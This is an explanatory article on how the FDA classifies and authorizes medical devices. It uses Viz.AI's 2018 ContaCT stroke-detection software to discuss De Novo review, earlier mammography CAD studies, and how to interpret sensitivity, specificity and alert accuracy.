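# How the FDA authorizes AI-based clinical software: the 2018 Viz.AI stroke-detection case

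## How US law sorts medical devices and what each must show before sale

On February 13, 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the sale of Viz.AI's ContaCT, a program that analyzes CT scans of the brain and texts a stroke specialist when it finds signs of a blocked large artery. No comparable device was legally on the market, so the agency created a new category for it. Makers of similar products have since had an easier route into that category.

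The law behind this decision, the Medical Device Amendments, was enacted on May 28, 1976. It required the FDA to sort every device then on sale into one of three classes, based on how much regulation is needed to give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

### Three classes and a default

General controls are enough for a class I device, such as a manual toothbrush. These baseline rules require device makers to register with the agency, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice, keep records, report adverse events, and sell nothing adulterated or misbranded.

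Class II is for types of device that need more than general controls and that regulators know enough about to specify what else is needed. These extra requirements, called special controls, are set for each type of device and can include performance standards, particular tests before sale, or warnings on the label. The 1976 act provided only for performance standards, and Congress widened the list in 1990. The clinical mercury thermometer and Viz.AI's ContaCT are both in class II.

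Class III covers devices that support life, matter substantially to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, and for which too little is known to write adequate general or special controls. A replacement heart valve is a typical example. These devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to prove that the device is safe and effective without relying on its similarity to an earlier one.

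FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes class I devices as low to moderate risk, class II as moderate to high, and class III as high. This is a fair summary, but the statutory definitions, reproduced in FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), depend as much on what is known about a device as on how dangerous it is. A device about which little is known belongs in class I if its potential for harm is low, and class II may be enough for a more dangerous device whose risks are well understood. According to FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*, the agency has classified about 1,700 generic types of device, and roughly three quarters of the class I types need no premarket notification.

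This sorting dealt with products already on sale in 1976. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the order that added ContaCT's category to the Code of Federal Regulations, explains that a device of a new type falls into class III without any action by the FDA, "regardless of the level of risk posed by the new device." A phone alert that is the first of its kind therefore starts in the same class as the first artificial heart. The maker must then get the device out of class III or go through premarket approval.

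### The 510(k) comparison

Most makers keep a new device out of class III, the default, by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device, called the predicate device. They do this in a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the statute, which they must file at least 90 days before they intend to start selling. They may not sell the device until the FDA issues an order. If the agency agrees that the device is substantially equivalent, it joins the predicate's class and takes on the same requirements.

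The 510(k) is the usual route to market. Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* gives an older tally, in which 98 percent of devices needing premarket review went through 510(k) and the other 2 percent through premarket approval or its humanitarian variant. The tally lists no separate share for the route ContaCT took.

The FDA sets out the equivalence test as a flowchart, and a reviewer works through it in this order:

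1. Is the predicate legally on the market? Devices from before May 1976 qualify if they do not need premarket approval, as do devices the FDA has since cleared or placed in class I or II. Without a predicate the new device fails.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If they do not, the new device fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, meaning materials, design, energy source and other features? If they do, the FDA finds them equivalent and the test ends.
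4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the new device fails.
5. Are the maker's test methods acceptable, and do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one? It passes only if the answer to both is yes.

In the second question, "intended use" means the device's general purpose, which the FDA determines from the maker's proposed labeling. Indications for use are narrower and name the disease and the patients. For example, a scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, while making incisions in the cornea is an indication. A new indication often falls within the predicate's intended use, but not if it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not raise, or could make a known issue significantly worse.

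The FDA gives the example of a surgical device cleared to ablate (destroy) heart tissue, whose maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The device affects tissue in the same way as before, but the maker must now show that burning lines in a maze-like pattern corrects the rhythm. The larger burns also increase the risk of heart block and damage to nearby organs. Comparison with the old device cannot establish safety or effectiveness for this use, so the new claim needs premarket approval. The FDA also closely examines changes from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children, and from hospital to home. However, it attributed only about 10 percent of its findings of non-equivalence to a new intended use.

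The fourth question works in a similar way. Suppose the predicate is a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos and the new device does the same job with a laser. The laser fails because its heat might harm the embryo, a risk the FDA did not have to consider when it reviewed the mechanical tool. Its maker also cannot take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another with a different use, which is known as a split predicate.

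Since 1997, Congress has required the FDA to consider the least burdensome way to settle decisions that depend on data. The agency starts with a written description of the device, then considers bench tests (which include software validation), then animal studies if it needs them. It asks for clinical data when the other evidence is not enough. In 2014, its Office of Device Evaluation requested clinical data for fewer than one in ten 510(k)s. That figure is a poor guide to imaging software because a separate office handled radiology. For programs that display information about a patient's anatomy or physiology, the FDA warns in its guidance that a change in how the software does its analysis may call for testing on patients.

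A 510(k) therefore establishes a device's safety and effectiveness only relative to its predicate. The FDA relies in part on its earlier finding that there is reasonable assurance of the predicate's safety and effectiveness, and concentrates on the differences between the two devices. This avoids repeated work when the evidence for the predicate was strong, but it also means that a later device can match a weakly supported predicate and still be weakly supported itself. Because a newly cleared device can serve as a predicate, many later clearances can depend on the first decision in a line.

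### When there is nothing to compare

If a device fails this test only because the FDA finds the data insufficient, the maker can file a new 510(k) with better data. If it fails because no predicate exists, or because its intended use or technology is too different, better data will not help. The device is in class III, and the maker has to choose between premarket approval and a De Novo request.

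Premarket approval is the FDA's most stringent application for devices. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, the application includes laboratory studies on matters such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, as well as clinical investigations, with study protocols, complications, device failures, patient complaints, and tabulated data from every individual subject. The application must rest on "valid scientific evidence," which FDA regulations define fairly broadly. Well-controlled trials count, as do partially controlled studies and well-documented case histories by qualified experts, but isolated case reports and unsupported opinion do not. As written, the rules therefore do not always require a randomized trial, even for premarket approval. An approval covers only the applicant's own device, and the FDA's *PMA Approvals* compares it to "a private license."

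De Novo (Latin for "anew") is for devices that were placed in class III only because they were new. Congress created it in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. At first, a company had to file a 510(k) for a device with no predicate, wait for the FDA to reject it, and then ask the agency within 30 days to reconsider the class. Since the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012, a company that concludes there is no suitable predicate can send in a De Novo request without filing a 510(k) first. The original route also remains open, and Congress abolished its 30-day deadline in 2016.

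The FDA then decides whether general controls, alone or with special controls, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. As in premarket approval, it judges the device itself, but a device that succeeds goes into a lower class. If the agency declines the request, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* lists what happens if the agency grants the request. The maker can start selling the device, which can serve as a predicate from then on. The agency also writes a new classification regulation, with special controls if the device is in class II, and publishes a summary of the evidence.

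A De Novo grant also helps the company's competitors. The company does the work of defining the device category, and competitors can then submit a 510(k) comparing their own product to the company's. They cannot base a 510(k) on a device approved through a PMA.

By statute, the FDA must answer a De Novo request within 120 days. Viz.AI submitted its request on September 29, 2017, and the FDA's order is dated February 13, 2018, 137 calendar days later. The agency's current performance goal is also longer than the statutory limit, at 150 review days, not counting days when a request is on hold while the company answers questions. Viz.AI applied before the FDA had formal regulations on what a De Novo request must contain. The agency issued those in its rule *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), which took effect on January 3, 2022.

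### Cleared, granted, approved

The FDA *clears* a device through a 510(k), *grants* a De Novo request and *approves* a PMA. "Authorized" covers all three. Registration is separate from authorization. The FDA warns consumers that a company's entry in the agency's registration database does not mean the agency has reviewed the product, and that it does not issue the "FDA registration certificates" some sellers display.

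The FDA granted ContaCT's De Novo request because the device had no predicate. People commonly call it "FDA-cleared," but clearance would mean that the agency had compared it with a predicate. Muoio's article at the time, *Viz.ai's stroke-detecting CDS app receives FDA nod*, correctly named the De Novo pathway but a few paragraphs later referred inaccurately to "the premarket approval." The FDA itself wrote that it had "permitted marketing."

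A company that advertises a cleared device as "FDA approved" is misbranding it under US law, because clearance is a finding of equivalence and carries no official endorsement. In *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), the law firm Goodwin reported that its search of FDA records found four warning letters sent since 2017 for violations of this rule. Most were simple cases, such as websites that listed clearances under the heading "FDA Approvals."

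### Which software is a device

These rules apply only to devices. The statute defines devices largely by purpose, including the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, and the FDA has long regulated software with such a purpose. In December 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the device definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. One part of that section excludes certain clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide what to do for a patient.

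To escape regulation under this provision, software has to meet four conditions together:

- It is not intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image" or certain other signals and patterns, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, for example a lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
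- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

Image-reading software fails the first condition. The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued it on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version and, according to a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, reissued it on January 29. In it, the FDA counts CT scans as medical images and treats software that identifies normal or abnormal structures in them as a device. For example, a program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings, including a suggested diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, can stay outside the FDA's focus. If the same program also analyzes the image to produce the findings, it is a device that the agency intends to oversee.

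FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The agency issued it without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called unusual for changes of that size. The revision had a milder effect than Makary's description suggests. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found useful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift. The revision could do little to deregulate image analysis, because the image condition is in the statute, which guidance cannot repeal.

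Software like ContaCT would also have trouble meeting the fourth condition. The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review a recommendation when the task is critical and urgent, because they are unlikely to have enough time. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which grows stronger under time pressure. The FDA may therefore choose not to actively oversee a program that predicts a patient's general risk of future heart trouble, but it does oversee one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

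When the FDA announced the ContaCT decision, it described the product as "a type of clinical decision support software." That is true in the broad sense, but ContaCT was never the kind that the Cures Act excludes from the definition of a device. Software makers were arguing with the agency at the time over its draft guidance, and Muoio reported that an industry coalition wanted low-risk decision support, including some that relied on machine learning, to remain unregulated. That dispute did not affect ContaCT because the exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images.

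### Why an alert about a stroke is urgent

The FDA said in 2018 that about 795,000 people in the United States have a stroke each year. Most strokes happen because a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. In a large vessel occlusion (LVO), the clot blocks a major artery, so a large area loses its blood supply, which often causes death or severe disability.

Doctors look for an LVO with a CT angiogram (CTA), a CT scan taken after an injection of contrast dye. The dye makes the arteries look bright, and a blocked artery appears to stop short. Clot-dissolving drugs often fail on clots this large. The alternative is thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a thin tube through an artery, usually from the groin, up to the blockage and pulls or sucks the clot out.

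Smaller vessels keep some of the starved brain tissue alive for a while, but more of it dies the longer the blockage lasts, and removing the clot cannot revive dead tissue. Many hospitals can perform the scan but not remove the clot, so a patient may wait for a radiologist to read the images, for a phone call to a specialist, and then for an ambulance to another hospital. Software that alerts the specialist directly can shorten the first part of that wait, but the patient reaches treatment sooner only if everyone who acts after the alert also moves sooner.

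### How to score a detector

The alert also has to be right. Take an invented test on 300 scans, 100 of which show an LVO:

| | LVO present | No LVO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software sends an alert | 90 | 20 |
| Software sends no alert | 10 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag, here 180 of 200, also 90 percent. A missed LVO lowers sensitivity, and a false alarm lowers specificity.

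A doctor can't judge from either figure how far to trust a given alert, because that also depends on how common the disease is. In the invented test, 90 of the 110 alerts were correct. In a hospital where only one scan in ten shows an LVO, the same software would produce 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 scans.

A test on a sample also leaves some uncertainty, which statisticians express as a confidence interval, a range of values for the true figure that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 90 detections in 100 cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. For 900 in 1,000, it narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. If a company has to show that its software exceeds some minimum, the low end of the interval is the number to compare with that minimum.

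The balance between misses and false alarms is partly a choice. Detection software typically gives each scan a score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold in the example might let the software catch 95 of the 100 LVOs but raise its false alarms from 20 to 50, for a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 75 percent. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen scan with an LVO scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one. Software with a high area can still have a badly chosen threshold, and a hospital's alerts depend on the threshold in use.

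## What the FDA asked of image-reading software before 2018

Sensitivity and specificity can describe a program working alone or a doctor using it. Before ContaCT, the FDA's requirements for image-reading software mostly concerned the accuracy of doctors using it, because companies sold these programs as aids for radiologists reading the same scans.

### Software for mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CADe) came into American hospitals through breast screening. R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 marked suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for the radiologist to look at again. Because it was a new type of device, it was in class III and went through premarket approval. According to FDA records, the agency received the application on December 16, 1997, and approved it on June 26, 1998. An advisory panel had backed the device unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker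 CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. FDA medical officer William Sacks told the panel that ImageChecker could flag 31 to 44 percent more potentially positive mammograms than radiologists would otherwise identify.

Competing programs needed their own approvals. MammoReader's maker got one in January 2002, as the approval summary in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK* shows.

Early research mostly tested whether the software marked known cancers. For one study of ImageChecker, researchers gathered more than 1,000 biopsy-proven cancers from nearly 300,000 screening mammograms at 13 centers, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000), a report on a radiology news site. A collection like this can show how many cancers the program marks, but little about whether a radiologist will act on a mark or how many healthy women will have to come back for more tests because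 of false marks. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer.

Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002. Radiologists used it on fewer than 5 percent of US screening mammograms in 2001, but by 2008 they used it on 74 percent of those in the Medicare population.

Two large comparisons, published in 2007 and 2015, then examined results in ordinary practice. Both linked mammograms to cancer registries to count the cancers diagnosed within a year of screening. The first covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of those facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, which allowed a comparison of their results before and after. The second compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with detection software to 129,807 read without it, at 66 facilities from 2003 to 2009.

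| | Before software, 1998–2002 | After software, 1998–2002 | Without software, 2003–2009 | With software, 2003–2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

In the earlier period, the fall in specificity was statistically significant and the biopsy rate rose by about 20 percent. The apparent gain in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, since it was based on only 156 cancers after adoption. A follow-up through 2006 found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9 to 91.4 percent at facilities that adopted the software, and no change in sensitivity, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

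The second comparison no longer showed extra recalls, but it still showed no benefit from the software. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3 percent) than without it (89.6 percent). The researchers advised caution about this subgroup result. One possible explanation is that radiologists relax when the software leaves an area unmarked. An earlier reader study had found that they were more likely to pass over a visible cancer in that situation.

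The study did not randomly assign these facilities to use the software, so unmeasured differences between patients or radiologists could have affected the results. But the researchers adjusted for age, time since the last mammogram and other factors, and a study this large would probably have detected a large improvement.

### The 2012 guidance

On July 3, 2012, after two advisory panel meetings and a 2009 draft, the FDA issued two guidance documents on CADe. One covered 510(k) submissions, including standalone performance tests. The other, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2012), covered tests with clinicians. Both were recommendations, and a company could propose another method. Some CADe products were already in class II and needed only a 510(k), while mammography software remained in class III.

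In a standalone test, the company runs the software on a set of scans, without a clinician using it, and compares its marks with a reference answer, such as a biopsy result or expert judgment. The FDA wanted more than a standalone test for many CADe products because a mark helps a patient only by influencing the doctor who sees it. The doctor's response can depend on when the marks appear, how many there are and what they look like.

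The most direct way to measure that response is a field test on current patients, but a rare disease requires a very large number of them. Reliably measuring the effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms, according to the 2007 mammography comparison. The FDA therefore also accepted reader studies on stored scans, with a higher share of diseased cases than a clinic would see. Companies could also include a higher share of difficult cases.

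The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians read the same set of scans with and without the software. They can do this in two ways:

- In a sequential study, the reader records an opinion, then sees the software's output and records a second opinion.
- In a crossover study, the reader sees half the scans with the software and half without, then swaps them in a later session. The FDA recommended a gap of at least four weeks so that readers would forget the cases.

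Suppose three radiologists read 100 invented scans, 40 with cancer and 60 without:

| Reader | Cancers found alone | Cancers found with software | False alarms alone | False alarms with software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 28 | 32 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 32 | 34 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 36 | 34 | 12 | 12 |
| Average rate | 80% | 83.3% | 15% | 16.7% |

Average sensitivity rises by 3.3 percentage points. But reader A gains 10 points, reader B gains 5 and reader C loses 5, and three other radiologists might have given a different average. The standard error from the differences between readers alone is about 4.4 points, more than the gain. A different set of 40 cancers would also have changed the result. Treating the 120 cancer readings as 120 separate patients would make the result look far more certain than it is. The FDA asked for confidence intervals that account for variation among both readers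 and cases.

The published study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* made this mistake. In it, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers were found after a negative screening. The radiologists caught the cancer in 42.1 percent of readings with the software, up from 32.2 percent without it. The significance test treated the 589 readings of those 31 cancers as independent.

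Those radiologists also recalled more women without cancer, 23.9 percent compared with 16.9 percent. Sensitivity and false alarms will both rise if the marks merely make readers quicker to call something suspicious. To distinguish this effect from better judgment, the FDA recommended that readers also rate how suspicious each case looks, for example on a 100-point scale. The company can then draw one ROC curve for readings with the software and another for readings without it. The agency preferred a measure based on these curves as the main result, with sensitivity and specificity also reported.

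A premarket approval study would normally compare readers with and without the software. For a 510(k), the company could instead compare its product directly with the predicate software. The experts who set the reference answers were not to serve as readers, and the agency discouraged companies from testing a retrained program on scans they had already used.

The guidance listed many weaknesses that even a careful study of this kind has. Readers may guess that the set contains an unusual number of cancers and become more suspicious. They also know that no patient's care depends on their decisions. In a sequential study, the second opinion benefits from extra time as well as from the software, and a reader may hold back on the first opinion because a second is coming. The 2007 mammography comparison had already given reason for this caution.

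### QuantX and the first diagnosis category

The guidance did not cover computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), which helps a doctor judge what a finding is. The FDA created a category for CADx in July 2017, when it granted a De Novo request for QuantX, a breast MRI program from Quantitative Insights.

The radiologist clicks on a suspicious lesion in the scan, and QuantX outlines it and measures its shape, texture and uptake of contrast dye. The program combines these measurements into a single score and shows the 45 most similar lesions from a database of cases with known diagnoses. The score is not a probability of cancer, and the radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

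The company tested QuantX in a sequential study, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *QuantX*. Nineteen radiologists read 111 MRI cases, 54 with cancer and 57 without. Each radiologist judged a case with conventional tools and locked in an answer, then judged it again with QuantX. A large share of the cases were difficult, and the radiologists did not see earlier scans or the patients' histories.

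The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.706 to 0.758. This means that, given one case with cancer and one without, the radiologists would rate the case with cancer as more suspicious about 76 percent of the time, up from 71 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0.002 to 0.102, with a p-value of 0.041. A second standard method of calculating the area gave almost the same improvement, 0.049, but its confidence interval just included zero and its p-value was 0.055. The company's protocol had not specified which method would take precedence if the two disagreed. The FDA concluded that the study "marginally met the primary endpoint."

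The summary also describes other weaknesses. Thirteen cases came from an earlier reader study of a similar device, and the training materials gave readers an optimistic account of the software's accuracy. QuantX scored 0.86 when the company tested it on its own database, but the FDA did not count this as independent validation because the program had been trained on those cases. On the study cases, using lesion outlines produced from the radiologists' clicks, the program alone scored 0.71, about the same as the radiologists without it.

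The FDA nevertheless found that the probable benefits outweighed the risks. It expected some users to improve little, but thought the software was unlikely to make them worse. Under the new category's special controls, companies with later CADx products for suspected cancer must report how the software performs on its own and show that it improves readers' performance. Under *QuantX*, the improvement could thus be fairly small, but a company still had to test radiologists using the product.

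### Marks, assessments and alerts

A program's product type depends largely on what it shows the user. Given a scan with a small abnormality, CADe software would mark the spot while the radiologist reads the scan. CADx software would assess the abnormality, for instance by giving the likelihood that it is cancer. Computer-aided triage (CADt) software would flag the whole scan for early attention, by sending someone a message or moving the scan up the radiologist's list.

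An alert-only product did not clearly fit any category that existed in 2017. CADe software directs attention to part of an image during a reading, whereas a stroke alert goes to a specialist who may not be reading scans. The new CADx category covered software that characterizes lesions suspicious for cancer. Under the 510(k) test, a product with a different intended use could not use these devices as predicates.

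In 2012, the FDA used the term "computer-triage" for software that reduces or removes part of a clinician's work, such as a program that picks out normal MRI scans so that no doctor needs to read them. An alert like ContaCT's changes less, because a radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way. The alert is meant to save time, which it can do without making the reading more accurate. A conventional reader study would not have measured the time saved, and Viz.AI did not submit one.

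### Image analyzers move to class II

In June 2018, four months after the ContaCT decision, the FDA proposed to move the remaining class III detection programs into class II. The final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), appeared on January 22 and took effect on February 21. It covers software that marks possible breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. A new product of this kind now needs a 510(k) instead of a PMA.

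The FDA argued that these programs had safety profiles similar to those of CADe products already in class II, according to *FDA classifies three radiology devices into class*, by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency also argued that reader studies could reduce the risk from false results by showing that readers do better with the software, so the special controls require evidence of that improvement. MammoScreen 4, a mammography program cleared in July 2025, came with three multi-reader, multi-case studies, according to Innolitics.

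One commenter asked the FDA to require data from clinical use where necessary, to compare performance with pre-sale results. The agency refused, saying that it had regulated these devices for nearly 20 years without requiring such studies and that there had been no adverse event reports about them in the previous ten years. It kept its general power to order surveillance of a class II device under certain conditions.

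The lack of reports is weak evidence that the software worked well. A radiologist who orders an unnecessary biopsy after seeing a false mark, or who misses a cancer that the program left unmarked, has no obvious malfunction to report. Researchers detected the extra biopsies of 1998 to 2002 only by comparing results across tens of thousands of mammograms.

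## What Viz.AI submitted in 2017: the software and its test

Viz.AI tested ContaCT on 300 scans that hospitals had already taken and acted on, and counted the software's right and wrong alerts. For 44 of the patients, it also compared how long ContaCT took with how long a radiologist had taken to call a specialist. The FDA describes the software and the test in its decision summary for the De Novo request, reproduced in Innolitics' *ContaCT*. The agency redacted parts of the summary, including some details that matter for judging the results.

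### From the scanner to the phone

When a hospital takes a CTA of a patient's head and neck, ContaCT's forwarding software sends a copy to a remote server, and the original goes to the radiologist as usual. Software on the server analyzes the copy to determine whether to alert a specialist, who can view the images in a phone app.

The FDA covers the analysis in one short passage. *Method and System for Computer-Aided Triage* (Mansi and Golan, 2022), a Viz.ai patent, gives much more detail. Christopher Mansi was the company's chief executive when the FDA authorized ContaCT. The patent goes back to applications from June and July 2017, shortly before the De Novo request. It lists many alternative designs, so its numbers are examples and may not match the settings of the product the FDA reviewed.

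The server first looks for a complete set of thin slices taken straight across the head. It then checks for problems that would spoil a measurement. CT scanners record brightness in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and bone is in the hundreds or higher. In the patent's examples, a spot in the brain above about 3,000 units is metal, such as a clip from an earlier aneurysm operation, and the software rejects the scan. It also rejects a scan if too little of the brain is brighter than 100 units, because the scanner probably took the pictures before the dye arrived. A large area of brain in the topmost slice means the scan cut off part of the head.

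If the scan passes, the software removes the skull from the images and lines up the brain with a reference scan. It then marks the large arteries. In the patent's preferred version, it does this with a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognize shapes from labeled examples. The arteries in the patent's main example are the end of the internal carotid, which carries blood from the neck into the brain, and M1, the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery. The software draws a line down the center of the marked vessel, extends it for as long as the next points are bright enough to contain dye, trims off short side branches and measures the line's length.

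ContaCT sends an alert if the length is less than 60 mm. For example, if a clot stops the dye 35 mm along the measured path, the length is about 35 mm and the specialist gets an alert. Machine learning helps find the artery, but the software decides whether to send an alert by comparing the length with the fixed 60 mm threshold.

According to the patent, the two stretches of artery together measured somewhere between 50 and 60 mm, and the inventors deliberately set the threshold above that length, at 60 mm. In an open artery, the line can continue into the vessels beyond and pass 60 mm. With a higher threshold, more lines count as too short, so the software catches more LVOs but also raises more false alarms. Mansi and Golan accepted the extra false alarms because they expected each one to take a specialist less than five minutes.

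The line's length alone can be misleading. If some dye leaks past a partial blockage, the line continues as if the artery were open. In some people, the artery to the back of the brain branches directly off the carotid, and the line can follow that branch instead of stopping at the clot. The patent includes extra checks for both cases. The FDA's description of ContaCT doesn't mention these checks, so the version the agency reviewed may not have had them.

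The alert in the patent's drawings reads "Urgent: Suspected LVO." The specialist can open a compressed copy of the scan on the phone, scroll through it, zoom in and adjust the contrast, but ContaCT does not mark the suspected clot. According to the label, specialists should view the full images on a diagnostic workstation and talk to the treating doctor before deciding anything. If the software finds no LVO, or rejects the scan, it sends no alert and the patient waits for the radiologist as before.

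Viz.AI also submitted the usual engineering documents for medical software, including hazard analyses, cybersecurity plans and test records. It reported that version 1.0, which it used in the accuracy study, had passed all its tests and had no unresolved defects. The company later renamed the product Viz LVO, as Innolitics records, and most research since then uses that name.

### The accuracy study

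The 300 CTAs came from two clinical sites in the United States. About half showed an LVO. All the patients were older than 22 and had been through a hospital's stroke protocol, the standard set of checks for a suspected stroke.

Neuroradiologists, who specialize in images of the brain and nerves, read every scan and decided whether it showed signs of an LVO that called for further review. If they disagreed, another neuroradiologist cast the deciding vote. In its news release, the FDA said that the study assessed the software "against the performance of two trained neuro-radiologists." But the study treated the doctors' opinions as the correct answers, so any disagreement with them counted as an error by the software. The doctors worked from the CTA alone, so a blockage that was not visible on the scan counted as no LVO.

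| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 81.2% to 92.5% |
| Specificity | 89.6% | 83.7% to 93.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.91 | not published |

Each group had about 150 scans, so ContaCT missed around 18 LVOs and raised around 16 false alarms. The company's press release, *Viz.ai Granted De Novo FDA Clearance for First Artificial Intelligence Triage Software* (2018), rounded both percentages to "90% sensitivity and specificity," which overstates the sensitivity of 87.8 percent.

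Viz.AI set minimum goals for sensitivity and specificity before the study. The FDA says that ContaCT's results exceeded them, but it redacted the goals from the public summary, so readers can't tell how hard the test was. If the low end of each confidence interval had to exceed its goal, the goals were below 81.2 percent for sensitivity and 83.7 percent for specificity. If only the observed figures had to exceed the goals, the goals could have been several points higher.

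Another redaction keeps the public from checking whether the training scans came from different patients, or different hospitals, than the 300 test scans. Viz.AI trained the software on CTAs from several facilities and chose the best threshold in the last phase of training. The sentence after that description begins "The training cases are" and the rest is blacked out. The FDA may well have checked whether the two sets overlapped, as it had for QuantX.

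The study could exclude scans that were technically poor. The listed reasons were:

- metal in the brain, or no visible dye because of bad timing
- missing slices, slices in the wrong order, or slices thicker than 0.625 mm
- uneven spacing between pixels, or images not taken straight across the head
- an incomplete skull

These reasons closely match the software's own filters, so the study tested ContaCT on the kind of scan it accepts. That is a fair test of the algorithm, but it overestimates the share of all LVO patients who would get an alert. If the filters rejected one LVO scan in 20, for example, the share would fall from 87.8 to 83.4 percent. *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies*, a review, describes a later evaluation of Viz LVO on 650 CTAs that had 41 cases that the software did not process because of metal, weak contrast, patient movement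 or uneven slices.

The FDA also published no results by hospital, scanner, age, sex or clot location, although its rules for the new category require enough cases from important subgroups. Clot location probably matters a lot for software that measures one stretch of artery. The review *Artificial intelligence in ischemic stroke images* cites a study in which Viz LVO detected every clot at the end of the internal carotid and 93 percent of those in M1, but only 49 percent in M2, the smaller branches just beyond. At those rates, sensitivity would be about 89 percent in a test with 90 M1 clots and 10 M2 clots, but about 80 percent with 70 M1 clots and 30 M2 clots. Doctors do not always count M2 clots as LVOs.

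The study was too small to measure performance in small subgroups precisely anyway. If ContaCT had caught 26 of 30 LVOs scanned on one brand of scanner, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity on that brand would run from about 69 to 96 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a good result from a poor one.

### How many alerts would be right

Because half the test scans showed an LVO, an alert in the study was more likely to be correct than one would be in most hospitals. The table applies ContaCT's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 scans at different rates of LVO.

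| Scans with an LVO | Correct alerts | Missed LVOs | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (as in the study) | 439 | 61 | 52 | 89% |
| 20% | 176 | 24 | 83 | 68% |
| 10% | 88 | 12 | 94 | 48% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 99 | 31% |

At a rate of 10 percent, the software sends 182 alerts, and only 88 of them, or 48 percent, are correct.

This figure is less precise than it looks because the study's results are uncertain. At a rate of 10 percent, the share of correct alerts would be 36 percent at the low ends of both confidence intervals and 63 percent at the high ends.

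*Head-to-head comparison of commercial artificial intelligence solutions* compared two competing products at one stroke center, and the results were close to what this arithmetic predicts. Of 253 scans, 29 showed an LVO, about 11 percent. RAPID LVO had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 86 percent, close to ContaCT's figures, and 45 percent of its alerts were correct. CINA LVO had a specificity of 98 percent, and 85 percent of its alerts were correct, but it detected only 76 percent of the LVOs.

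When LVOs are rare, the share of alerts that are correct depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. *Computer-aided imaging analysis in acute ischemic stroke* reports a specificity of 82.5 percent for Viz LVO in ALADIN, a study of 875 patients. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled 11 studies of various products and found a specificity of 95 percent. If 10 percent of patients had an LVO, 36 percent of alerts would be correct with the sensitivity and specificity from ALADIN, and 66 percent with those from the pooled studies.

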